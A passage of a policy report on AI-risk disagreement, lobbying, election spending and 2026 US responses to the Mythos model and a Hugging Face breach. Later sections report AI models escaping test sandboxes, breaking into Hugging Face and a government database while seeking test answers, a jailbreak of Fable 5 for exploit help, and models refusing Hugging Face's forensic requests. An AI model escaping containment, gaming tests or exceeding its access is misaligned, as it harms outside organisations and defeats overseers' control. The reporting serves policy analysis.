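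The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. If governments heed a warning, the experts who gave it may therefore lower their risk estimates.

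The groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was about a self-copying AI, but learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average.

Timelines for powerful AI explained little of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They differed over what would follow:

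- The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450.
- They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- Skeptics thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for a very capable AI.
- The concerned group had less faith that society would respond adequately to the danger.

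These differences reflected different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is obviously right, and no experiment before 2030 is likely to decide between them.

The two sides' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low human well-being in that time. With only 22 participants, the study cannot show how experts in general would respond to such a debate, but it casts doubt on whether governments could get the two camps to agree by having them debate.

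### From perceived agreement to public support

The gateway belief model, a theory from climate communication research, describes how expert agreement could influence politics. According to the model, when people learn that nearly all climate scientists agree that climate change is real and caused by humans, they become more convinced of it themselves and worry about it more. That belief and worry then increase their support for public action.

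Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested such messages on 10,527 people recruited through social media. Participants initially estimated, on average, that about 85% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. One group then read that the true figure was 97%, a second group read both that and that 88% of experts considered climate change a crisis, and a control group read neither. The table gives the effects of the 97% message in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

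| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 puts the average reader of the message above about 68% of the control group. An effect of 0.02 puts that reader above about 51%, barely more than the 50% expected from no effect. The message changed what people thought scientists believed much more than what they wanted governments to do, and adding the 88% figure did not help.

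Geiger and colleagues measured only the direct effect on each outcome, not whether a change in one led to a change in the next, so the study does not refute the gateway model. Some earlier experiments, mostly in the United States, found that messages about expert agreement indirectly raised support for action. People may also need to hear a message many times. Still, a single statement that experts agree, even almost unanimously, seems too weak to create public demand for a policy.

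### Agreement about AI

AI experts have no consensus figure to publicize like the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming. The most accurate short message from the 2023 survey would be that 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and readers would learn as much from it about disagreement as about danger. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that even a little perceived dissent among environmental scientists can weaken a consensus message. Opponents of climate policy had to exaggerate doubt about the science, but leading AI scientists really do disagree, and opponents of AI regulation can quote them.

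The closest test of the gateway model on AI concerned the technology's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased perceived agreement, which led to more favorable beliefs and more hope, and through these to more support for AI research. This suggests that the gateway model can apply to AI, but hope about a useful technology may spread more easily than fear of a remote disaster. No one seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI's dangers, in which people are told how far experts agree or disagree and then asked whether they support regulation. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi varied the type of risk, not the amount of agreement.

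Public trust in the experts may also matter. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), Americans see AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they think AI research is causing unintended consequences. But political ideology predicts these views less well than it predicts views of climate science. AI experts may therefore start with less trust than climate scientists but face a less politically divided public.

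Public opinion on AI differs from expert opinion, though not always in the same direction. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) found that American voters rated AI's risks as both more likely and more harmful than experts did, and that voters wanted slower development. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. But in the June results, the public gave only a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. Many people seem to dislike where AI is going without expecting a disaster on that scale.

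Campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction from AI has not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Such messages may win support for regulating AI, but not necessarily for rules that address loss of control.

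### Must experts agree on a probability?

Officials may not need experts to agree on a probability. One of the skeptics in the eight-week study thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". On this view, experts need to agree only that they cannot rule out a catastrophe.

The skeptics' and the concerned group's estimates of the risk justify some of the same measures, but not all. A measure is worth adopting if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100,000 times as much as a reporting rule, and the rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth adopting if that chance is above 1 ÷ (0.1 × 100,000), or 0.01%, and both the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% are above that threshold. Now suppose a ban on training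 larger models would cost 1,000 times as much as the rule and would halve the chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe would cost 100 times as much as the ban, so the ban is worth adopting only if the chance is above 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2%. The concerned group should therefore support the ban and the skeptics should oppose it, even if they disagree only about the probability.

Governments have acted roughly as this calculation would predict. Britain set up a safety institute in 2023 but declined to regulate, and California required only disclosure after rejecting a stricter bill. Industry resistance to costly rules would produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not prove that officials were weighing probabilities.

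"Cannot be excluded" is also a low standard that many imaginary dangers would meet. The warning about mirror bacteria gave no agreed probability either, but it explained step by step how the harm could happen, and other scientists could test several of the steps. A similar account for AI would be more useful to officials than another average of guesses. It would also have to cover the dangers of the remedy. The experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues ranked extreme concentration of power among the most severe AI risks, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that strict limits on who may develop AI would cause it.

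Researchers know little about how politicians interpret disagreement among experts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that surveys of political elites are rarer than surveys of the public or AI experts. But the institute's panel has forecast what governments will do. In June 2026, its median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The panel put the chance of AI killing 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by 2031 at no more than 25%. It thus considered a restriction more likely than harm on that scale, though a smaller incident could still prompt a government to act.

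## Industry messaging against and alongside expert warnings

Lawmakers hear AI scientists disagree, and they also hear from the companies that build AI. In the 1990s, the oil and car companies in the Global Climate Coalition publicly disputed the danger of climate change, though their own advisers accepted it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, warn that AI could be catastrophic while they keep building it. Their companies also lobby, and some of their executives fund election campaigns on opposite sides of the debate over regulation.

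### Why a seller would call its product dangerous

A company's warning is informative only if the company is less likely to give it when the danger is small. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and believes a company would warn of a real danger 80% of the time and of an imaginary one 20% of the time. After a warning, the official's estimate should rise to 80%. But if warnings also attract customers, so that the company would give one 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real, the estimate should stay at 50%.

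Some of the companies' actions are hard to explain as salesmanship. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Employees have also acted against their employers' apparent interests. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to a group that favors light regulation, partly because OpenAI staff revolted, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*. OpenAI researchers have given their own money to candidates who want stricter rules.

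There is also evidence for the marketing explanation. When Anthropic disclosed in April that its Mythos model could find software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, it was both warning the public and advertising what the model could do. If the warnings are advertising, they have worked much better on investors than on the public. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at close to $1 trillion and are preparing to sell shares to the public. But Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that the companies had underestimated public hostility to systems that, by their own account, will automate jobs "and maybe kill us all".

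A more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology companies' political spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic wants the government to crack down on large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's output. That might slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators.

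California's law and the main federal draft of 2026 put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This does not fit well with the simplest version of the regulatory capture charge, that large companies want rules to drive out small ones. It is more plausible that large companies would accept a mild federal law to get rid of stricter state ones.

Officials can gauge whether a company's warnings are sincere by checking whether it supports rules that would burden it. OpenAI does poorly on this test. It opposed SB 1047, and while Altman spoke of pacing development, Brockman was among the largest donors to a campaign against state regulation. Anthropic does better, though the California law it endorsed in 2025 mostly required what it already did. The companies' warnings may still be true, but officials should give more weight to scientists with no commercial stake,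 or to test results that outsiders can check.

### Lobbying in Washington

Federal filings list what a company spends on lobbying and the subjects it raises, but not which side it takes. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting, says that OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million respectively, similar to earlier years. The companies were trying to limit regulation and influence rules on data centers and advanced models.

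Lobbying spending rose again from July to September, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year before, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Meta also lobbies on matters that have little to do with AI, so its total overstates how much it spent on AI rules.

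These are small sums for such companies, and they aren't all spent in support of the same policies. The year's election spending was not all against regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### The super PACs and the November elections

Leading the Future, the first large super PAC devoted to AI, started in August 2025. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the group $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. By April 2026 the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

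Public First formed to oppose it. Anthropic gave $40 million to a related nonprofit on the condition that the money not go toward elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026, republishing an NPR report). The condition is less strict than it sounds, because a network that receives money for public education can spend more of its other money on candidates.

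*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs on the 2026 congressional races. Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million. White's tracker puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. Neither figure covers all of the networks' activity. For example, Leading the Future also funded a group that supported a candidate for governor of Florida.

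| Network | Main backers | Aim | Record in the November elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light regulation under one national law | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic (through the nonprofit), Amodei, AI researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
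| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers, teachers' unions | Make AI industry money a political liability | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Regulation of AI and data centers | All six candidates it opposed lost |

The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First supported him. The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to Sledge, about 42% of their primary spending. Fortune (2026) reported that the total reached $27 million with allied groups included. Bores finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and told both companies on election night that he would not take direction from them.

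Leading the Future had removed a critic, but voters chose another critic in his place. Supporters of regulation quoted in an article that Encode AI republished thought the money spent attacking Bores might even have helped him with people who distrusted the industry. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He made the industry's money a campaign issue and won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

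By the fall the networks had grown cautious. Just before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent its largest sum in a competitive race, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support.

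The election results are poor evidence of the effect of the spending. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and their results largely followed the same swing. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters named other issues, including corruption, the cost of living and the war in Iran.

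The results also don't show that expert warnings had won voters over. Much of the anger was about things people could see or expected to pay for. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and the usual complaints were about electricity bills, water and jobs. There is no ballot measure on loss of control of AI. To find out whether companies or independent experts persuade people more, researchers would have to show similar voters or legislators the same claim, attributed to different sources, and compare the effects. An election can't separate the two influences when both sides advertise and dozens of other issues matter.

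Money can also influence politicians who never face an attack. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor, told Curi that he donated to candidates open to regulation because he feared a wealthy group would frighten politicians into silence. The November results made that threat less convincing, at least for now, but Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is planning for 2028.

### The arguments against regulation

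The argument about competition with China worries supporters of regulation most, because many of them accept its premise. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose a military and economic lead without making anyone safer. Axios reports that open-weight models are closing the gap for China, which leaves less time for an American pause. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a weak one against publishing a safety framework or reporting an accident, since neither takes long. Some safety rules, such as those that protect model weights from theft, would help preserve the lead, because a rival that steals the weights does not need to catch up through research. Those who want a slowdown mostly ask for an international one, which would require China to agree and each side to be able to check the other.

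Opponents also say that regulation will reduce innovation in the country. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice objected that compulsory audits in a 2026 draft federal bill could expose companies' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Much more is at stake in a general slowdown of AI. According to an estimate in Axios, about 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so a sudden halt would reduce many people's savings.

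The reply to the objection about innovation is that the rules so far are narrow and cost companies little. The draft's penalty was $1 million per violation, about one millionth of what OpenAI or Anthropic is worth. American AI revenue was about $41 billion in 2025 and by some measures passed $100 billion in 2026, the first year of California's frontier law. One year is too short to show that the law had no economic cost, but the industry did not stall. The objection is much stronger against a licensing system or a cap on training.

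The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is mostly about administrative burden. WYSU reports that an advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of rules. The complaint has some basis because California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and companies operating nationwide have to track every such difference. But the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are very similar, and a large developer can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. Companies would gain more from a single national law if dozens of states passed conflicting rules. Critics of preemption answer that Congress could set a national minimum and let states add to it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that the 2026 draft instead "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

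Some opponents attack the people who give the warnings, calling them "doomers" and portraying them as a well-funded movement promoting an ideology. AI safety groups and donors did spend $48 million on the 2026 elections, and the foundation Coefficient Giving, a major funder of safety advocates, has close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic, according to Curi. By the fall, allies of President Trump were attacking Anthropic and the advocates linked to effective altruism. Journalists and legislators should ask about such ties, as they should about skeptics' funding. But the ties don't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and the "doomer" label fits badly because chief executives and former officials of both parties have signed the same warnings.

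The remaining objection, that the evidence is insufficient, probably describes the science most fairly. Researchers have seen loss of control mainly in contrived tests, and the UN panel found little evidence about which safeguards and policies work. But AI companies would struggle to use this objection as the oil companies did, because they published much of the worrying evidence themselves. The objection also supports only some kinds of inaction. Casper and colleagues argued that weak evidence is a poor reason to reject rules meant to produce more evidence.

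### The campaign for preemption

Since 2025, opponents of state AI regulation have tried to turn their complaint about a patchwork of state laws into federal law. They first put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* quotes Senator Chris Murphy explaining that people want AI "but they want to be protected from abuse". Democrats had found that going after chatbots that gave children dangerous advice felt like going after tobacco companies in the 1990s. Harms to identifiable children did much to defeat the ban, which would also have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk.

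The idea of preempting state AI laws was back by November 2025, and Republicans were openly divided over it. After supporters failed to attach it to the annual defense bill, Trump signed an executive order in December that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration needed judges or Congress to agree. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a dispute over Colorado's AI law as the test case. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

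In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report accidents and accept outside audits. California had dropped audits from its own law, so the draft was stricter in that important respect.

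The federal AI bill satisfied few people outside its sponsors. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", and the leaders of two unions replied with a "hard no". NetChoice disliked the audits, while Steinhauser liked them but wanted the states to keep leading. The bill would also freeze state rules for three years, which is a long time in a field that changes this fast.

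Obernolte and Trahan tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards "to avoid a patchwork", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

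*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier bills in Congress as of December 4, including a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, and none would override stronger state laws. It called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan had co-written a freeze on state laws only six months earlier. The Hugging Face breach, the warnings that followed it and the Democrats' victory in November all came in between, so the shift can't be attributed to any one of them. None of the three bills is law, and the administration could still win in court. But after a year and a half of lobbying, an executive order and a very large campaign fund, supporters of preemption had not passed it.

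### An open letter for open weights

In the summer of 2026 the companies also used an open letter, a tactic that safety campaigners favor. "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", dated July 24, defended open-weight models. Microsoft organized it, and 235 companies and organizations signed, including Nvidia, Amazon, the Linux Foundation and, later, OpenAI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read it as an attempt to discourage the US government from restricting such models on safety grounds. Officials had intervened against one of Anthropic's closed models the month before the letter.

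The signatories made their own safety argument, writing that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect and that relying on a few providers creates "single points of failure". Open weights, they argued, let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. They also defended distillation as an ordinary and widely used technique.

This is partly right, because anyone can study an open model's internal activity. But a company could give trusted evaluators the same access to a closed model without publishing the weights. The letter also gave no good answer to the problem that developers cannot recall an open model. A flaw that researchers find after release stays in every copy already downloaded.

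Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published a reply in which Amodei warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with stronger models than America's. He also said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Each side's view of safety matched its business. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Anthropic sells access to models that customers cannot download.

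On July 28, four days after the date on the companies' letter, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published Pacing the Frontier, a petition for international tools to slow AI development. A minister could not choose between the two appeals by counting signatures, because organizations signed the letter and individuals signed the petition, and some of those individuals worked for a company that had signed the letter. OpenAI signed the letter, which supported open weights, and Altman said the company had also helped shape the wording of the petition. The two positions are difficult to combine, because an agreement to slow the leading developers would not stop people who had already downloaded a powerful model from improving it.

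## 2026: how governments responded to the Mythos model and the Hugging Face breach

The open-weights letter and the employees' petition both appeared within a week of OpenAI's admission that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In April, before anyone had used its Mythos model to do harm, Anthropic had announced that the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The Mythos announcement and the Hugging Face breach allow a comparison between a capability disclosure and an incident, since both concerned cyberattacks and the same administration had to respond to both. The comparison is rough because officials had already been thinking about Mythos for three months by July.

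### The White House after Mythos

According to Bullock, the Trump administration spent the months before April dismissing national security risks from AI and mainly tried to override state safety laws. After Anthropic's announcement, senior officials began to talk about balancing innovation with safety. They considered requiring companies to get a license before releasing a frontier model, much as drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

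The administration settled on a milder measure, a June executive order calling for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models before release for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the government can access a model for up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

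The February edition of the International AI Safety Report described the same danger two months before Anthropic did, but it had no visible effect on the White House. Mythos was probably more persuasive than even a careful survey of the research because the government's own security specialists could try it out. It also raised the question of what would happen if a hostile state had the same tool, something they deal with every day.

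The change fell short of a general acceptance of AI safety concerns. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally been skeptical of those concerns and showed no public sign of changing his mind. Agencies also wanted Mythos for their own defense. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agency technology chiefs were complaining in June that the White House had not told them how to get access to the model or use it.

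### Export controls on a chatbot

On June 12 the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from going abroad, to bar foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

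In late June, Lutnick let selected companies and agencies use Mythos again, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). According to Lawfare, both models returned on July 1.

The US government enforced restraint on a frontier developer for less than three weeks. This was the highest step of government response, although no frontier model had yet caused a serious accident. The episode is the best counterexample in the AI record to the claim that governments act only after a disaster. The immediate trigger was a finding by researchers. Anthropic said the government acted after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model, which was meant for general use, to identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them.

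Other motives may have contributed. President Trump had regarded Anthropic as a national security threat, and changed his view only after the company responded "very quickly" and "responsibly", according to iTnews' *Trump no longer views Anthropic as national security threat*. Much of the commentary at the time was about personal quarrels between officials and the company's executives. An administration on better terms with Anthropic might have called the company before issuing an order.

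The restraint was also easy to impose. The department used its existing powers against one company, without asking Congress, and could drop the controls just as quickly. Bullock is undecided on whether the controls were wise, but objects that the company got no due process and that the legal basis was questionable. The government had apparently been surprised, two months after Anthropic had publicly described what Mythos could do.

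### A co-sponsor for the Great American AI Act

Mythos also had an effect in Congress, where Representative Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic sponsor for a bill that would preempt state AI laws. Lori Trahan finally agreed, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities had motivated her to support it.

Trahan's statement explains why the Great American AI Act appeared in June with sponsors from both parties, but it doesn't explain most of what the draft contained. Obernolte had wanted to preempt state laws since before Mythos, and Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency provisions repeated California's SB 53 almost word for word. SB 53 put into effect the advice of the governor's expert working group.

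The draft would also have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The center would have licensed independent auditors and written rules to keep them from depending on the companies they audit, which Illinois cannot easily do under its own law. The center, which dates from the wave of concern in 2023, would thus have become a regulator. In Kingdon's account, policy windows normally work this way. Specialists had the solution ready, and an event led a politician to take it up.

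### The breach, and five days without a culprit

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models had escaped their closed test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. They reached some internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

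Hugging Face made the breach public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16. The company reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on July 18 or 19, according to Covino and colleagues, and identified its own models as the source on July 21.

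For those five days the breach looked like a crime by someone who had used AI as a tool. Outsiders could see the harm, but OpenAI held the evidence of what had caused it, so the breach became known as a loss of control only after the company's announcement. No federal rule required OpenAI to report the escape, and the state laws probably didn't either. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's own computers, the public might never have heard about the escape.

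More cases became public after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic warned that its own models had also escaped from tests and gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Legislators who cited "recent incidents" that fall could have been referring to any of several cases, so not every later government response can be attributed to the Hugging Face breach.

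Covino and colleagues call the July breach a clear warning shot. It also has most of the features of Birkland's potential focusing event. It was sudden and rare, had an identifiable victim, and became known to the public and to policymakers at nearly the same time, but it did not cause serious harm. It was also open to more than one interpretation, as Birkland would expect. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the material looked like an attack in progress. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, but the episode was convenient for the companies that defended open weights a week later.

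### What the breach prompted and what was already in draft

Two bills reached the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. That is very little time to write a bill, which suggests that at least part of each was already drafted. The table separates what the breach contributed to each main response from what existed before.

| Response in 2026 | Contribution of the breach | What existed already |
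|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 23 | A fresh example of a model out of control | The shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Urgency, and perhaps some changes to the text | The June draft of the Great American AI Act |
| State sponsors' statement, September 3 | Part of its evidence of danger | The sponsors' own laws, and the employees' petition of July |
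| UN panel's brief, September 21 | Its entire subject | A plan for a series of such briefs |
| US–China channel for AI incidents, September 25 | Probably some urgency | Economic talks and a planned summit |
| House AI safety caucus, November 19 | One of two incidents it cited | Voters' concern about AI before the November elections |

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, with fines of up to $2 million a day for those that could not. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. The government's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

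Roll Call connected the bill to the breach, and Lieu's statement warned that powerful systems "can go rogue". But the bill's main idea was at least two years old, since it had been in SB 1047. A bipartisan pair in Congress was now proposing a nationwide requirement that California had dropped. The breach is the most likely reason they could do so without looking extreme, even if someone had drafted the bill before it happened.

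The FRONTIER Act came mostly from the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan kept the sections on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, and dropped those on education, the labor market and research. They had been revising the bill for seven weeks, and the breach had been public for only the last of them. But some of the new text closely fits the July breach, which would almost certainly have counted as a reportable loss of control. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, and within 72 hours rather than the 15 days allowed in the June draft.

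The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision seems to respond to the events of June at least as much as to those of July. It would replace the improvised export controls with an explicit power subject to hearings and time limits, and no other official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk. The threshold for suspension is high because the bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does. The July breach would have required a report but probably would not have justified a suspension.

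A later response depended more clearly on the breach. On September 3 the five main sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called recent behavior by AI agents, including "hacking companies in the real world", a warning shot, and asked the frontier companies to agree at once on a common framework for slowing development that outsiders could verify. They said they were appealing to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. These legislators had shown that a state can pass a frontier AI law before any serious incident, but the breach had convinced them that requiring companies to publish and report, as their laws did, was not enough.

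The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a group of House members, followed on November 19. Seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulation. The founders said that the breach and Anthropic's later warning had "underscored the need" for Congress to understand the risks better, according to Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. They also cited polling from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to manage it. A politician could join because of the polling alone, and membership requires almost nothing.

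### Which event moved Washington further?

The disclosure of Mythos's capabilities led to more government action than the Hugging Face breach did. Within about three months of the Mythos announcement, the government had created a voluntary testing program and briefly forced two models off the market. The breach led to statements, a caucus and several bills, none of which had become law by early December.

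This doesn't mean that disclosures generally move governments more than incidents do. The commerce secretary could impose export controls alone, while a bill needs both houses of Congress and usually the president. At the start of December, the breach was also less than five months old, and Birkland looks for an event's effects over two years. Some of the response was not public either. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret, safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, in The Information, reported that officials would not say how the voluntary program worked, so outsiders can't tell whether the breach led to tighter controls within it.

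The two events also raised different problems, and the government was better prepared for the first. Mythos looked like a weapon that foreigners might obtain, which export controls are meant to prevent. The breach was an accident inside an American company, with a model that its developer had not yet released. The June order does not clearly cover such a case, because its testing program is for models that a company is about to put on sale. Covino and colleagues recommend extending the program to the point when a company starts using a model internally. A version of GPT-5.6 was one of the models in the breach. OpenAI had initially limited GPT-5.6's release at the government's request, according to Lawfare, but restricting who can buy a model does not control what it does while the developer is testing it.

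### The UN panel reads the breach

On September 21, the UN scientific panel published a brief on the breach, which involved OpenAI's models. The panel released an unedited version so that it would be ready for world leaders' yearly meeting at the UN General Assembly in New York that month. The brief was the first of the short reports on emerging topics that, according to the United Nations, the panel had promised when it launched its first assessment in July.

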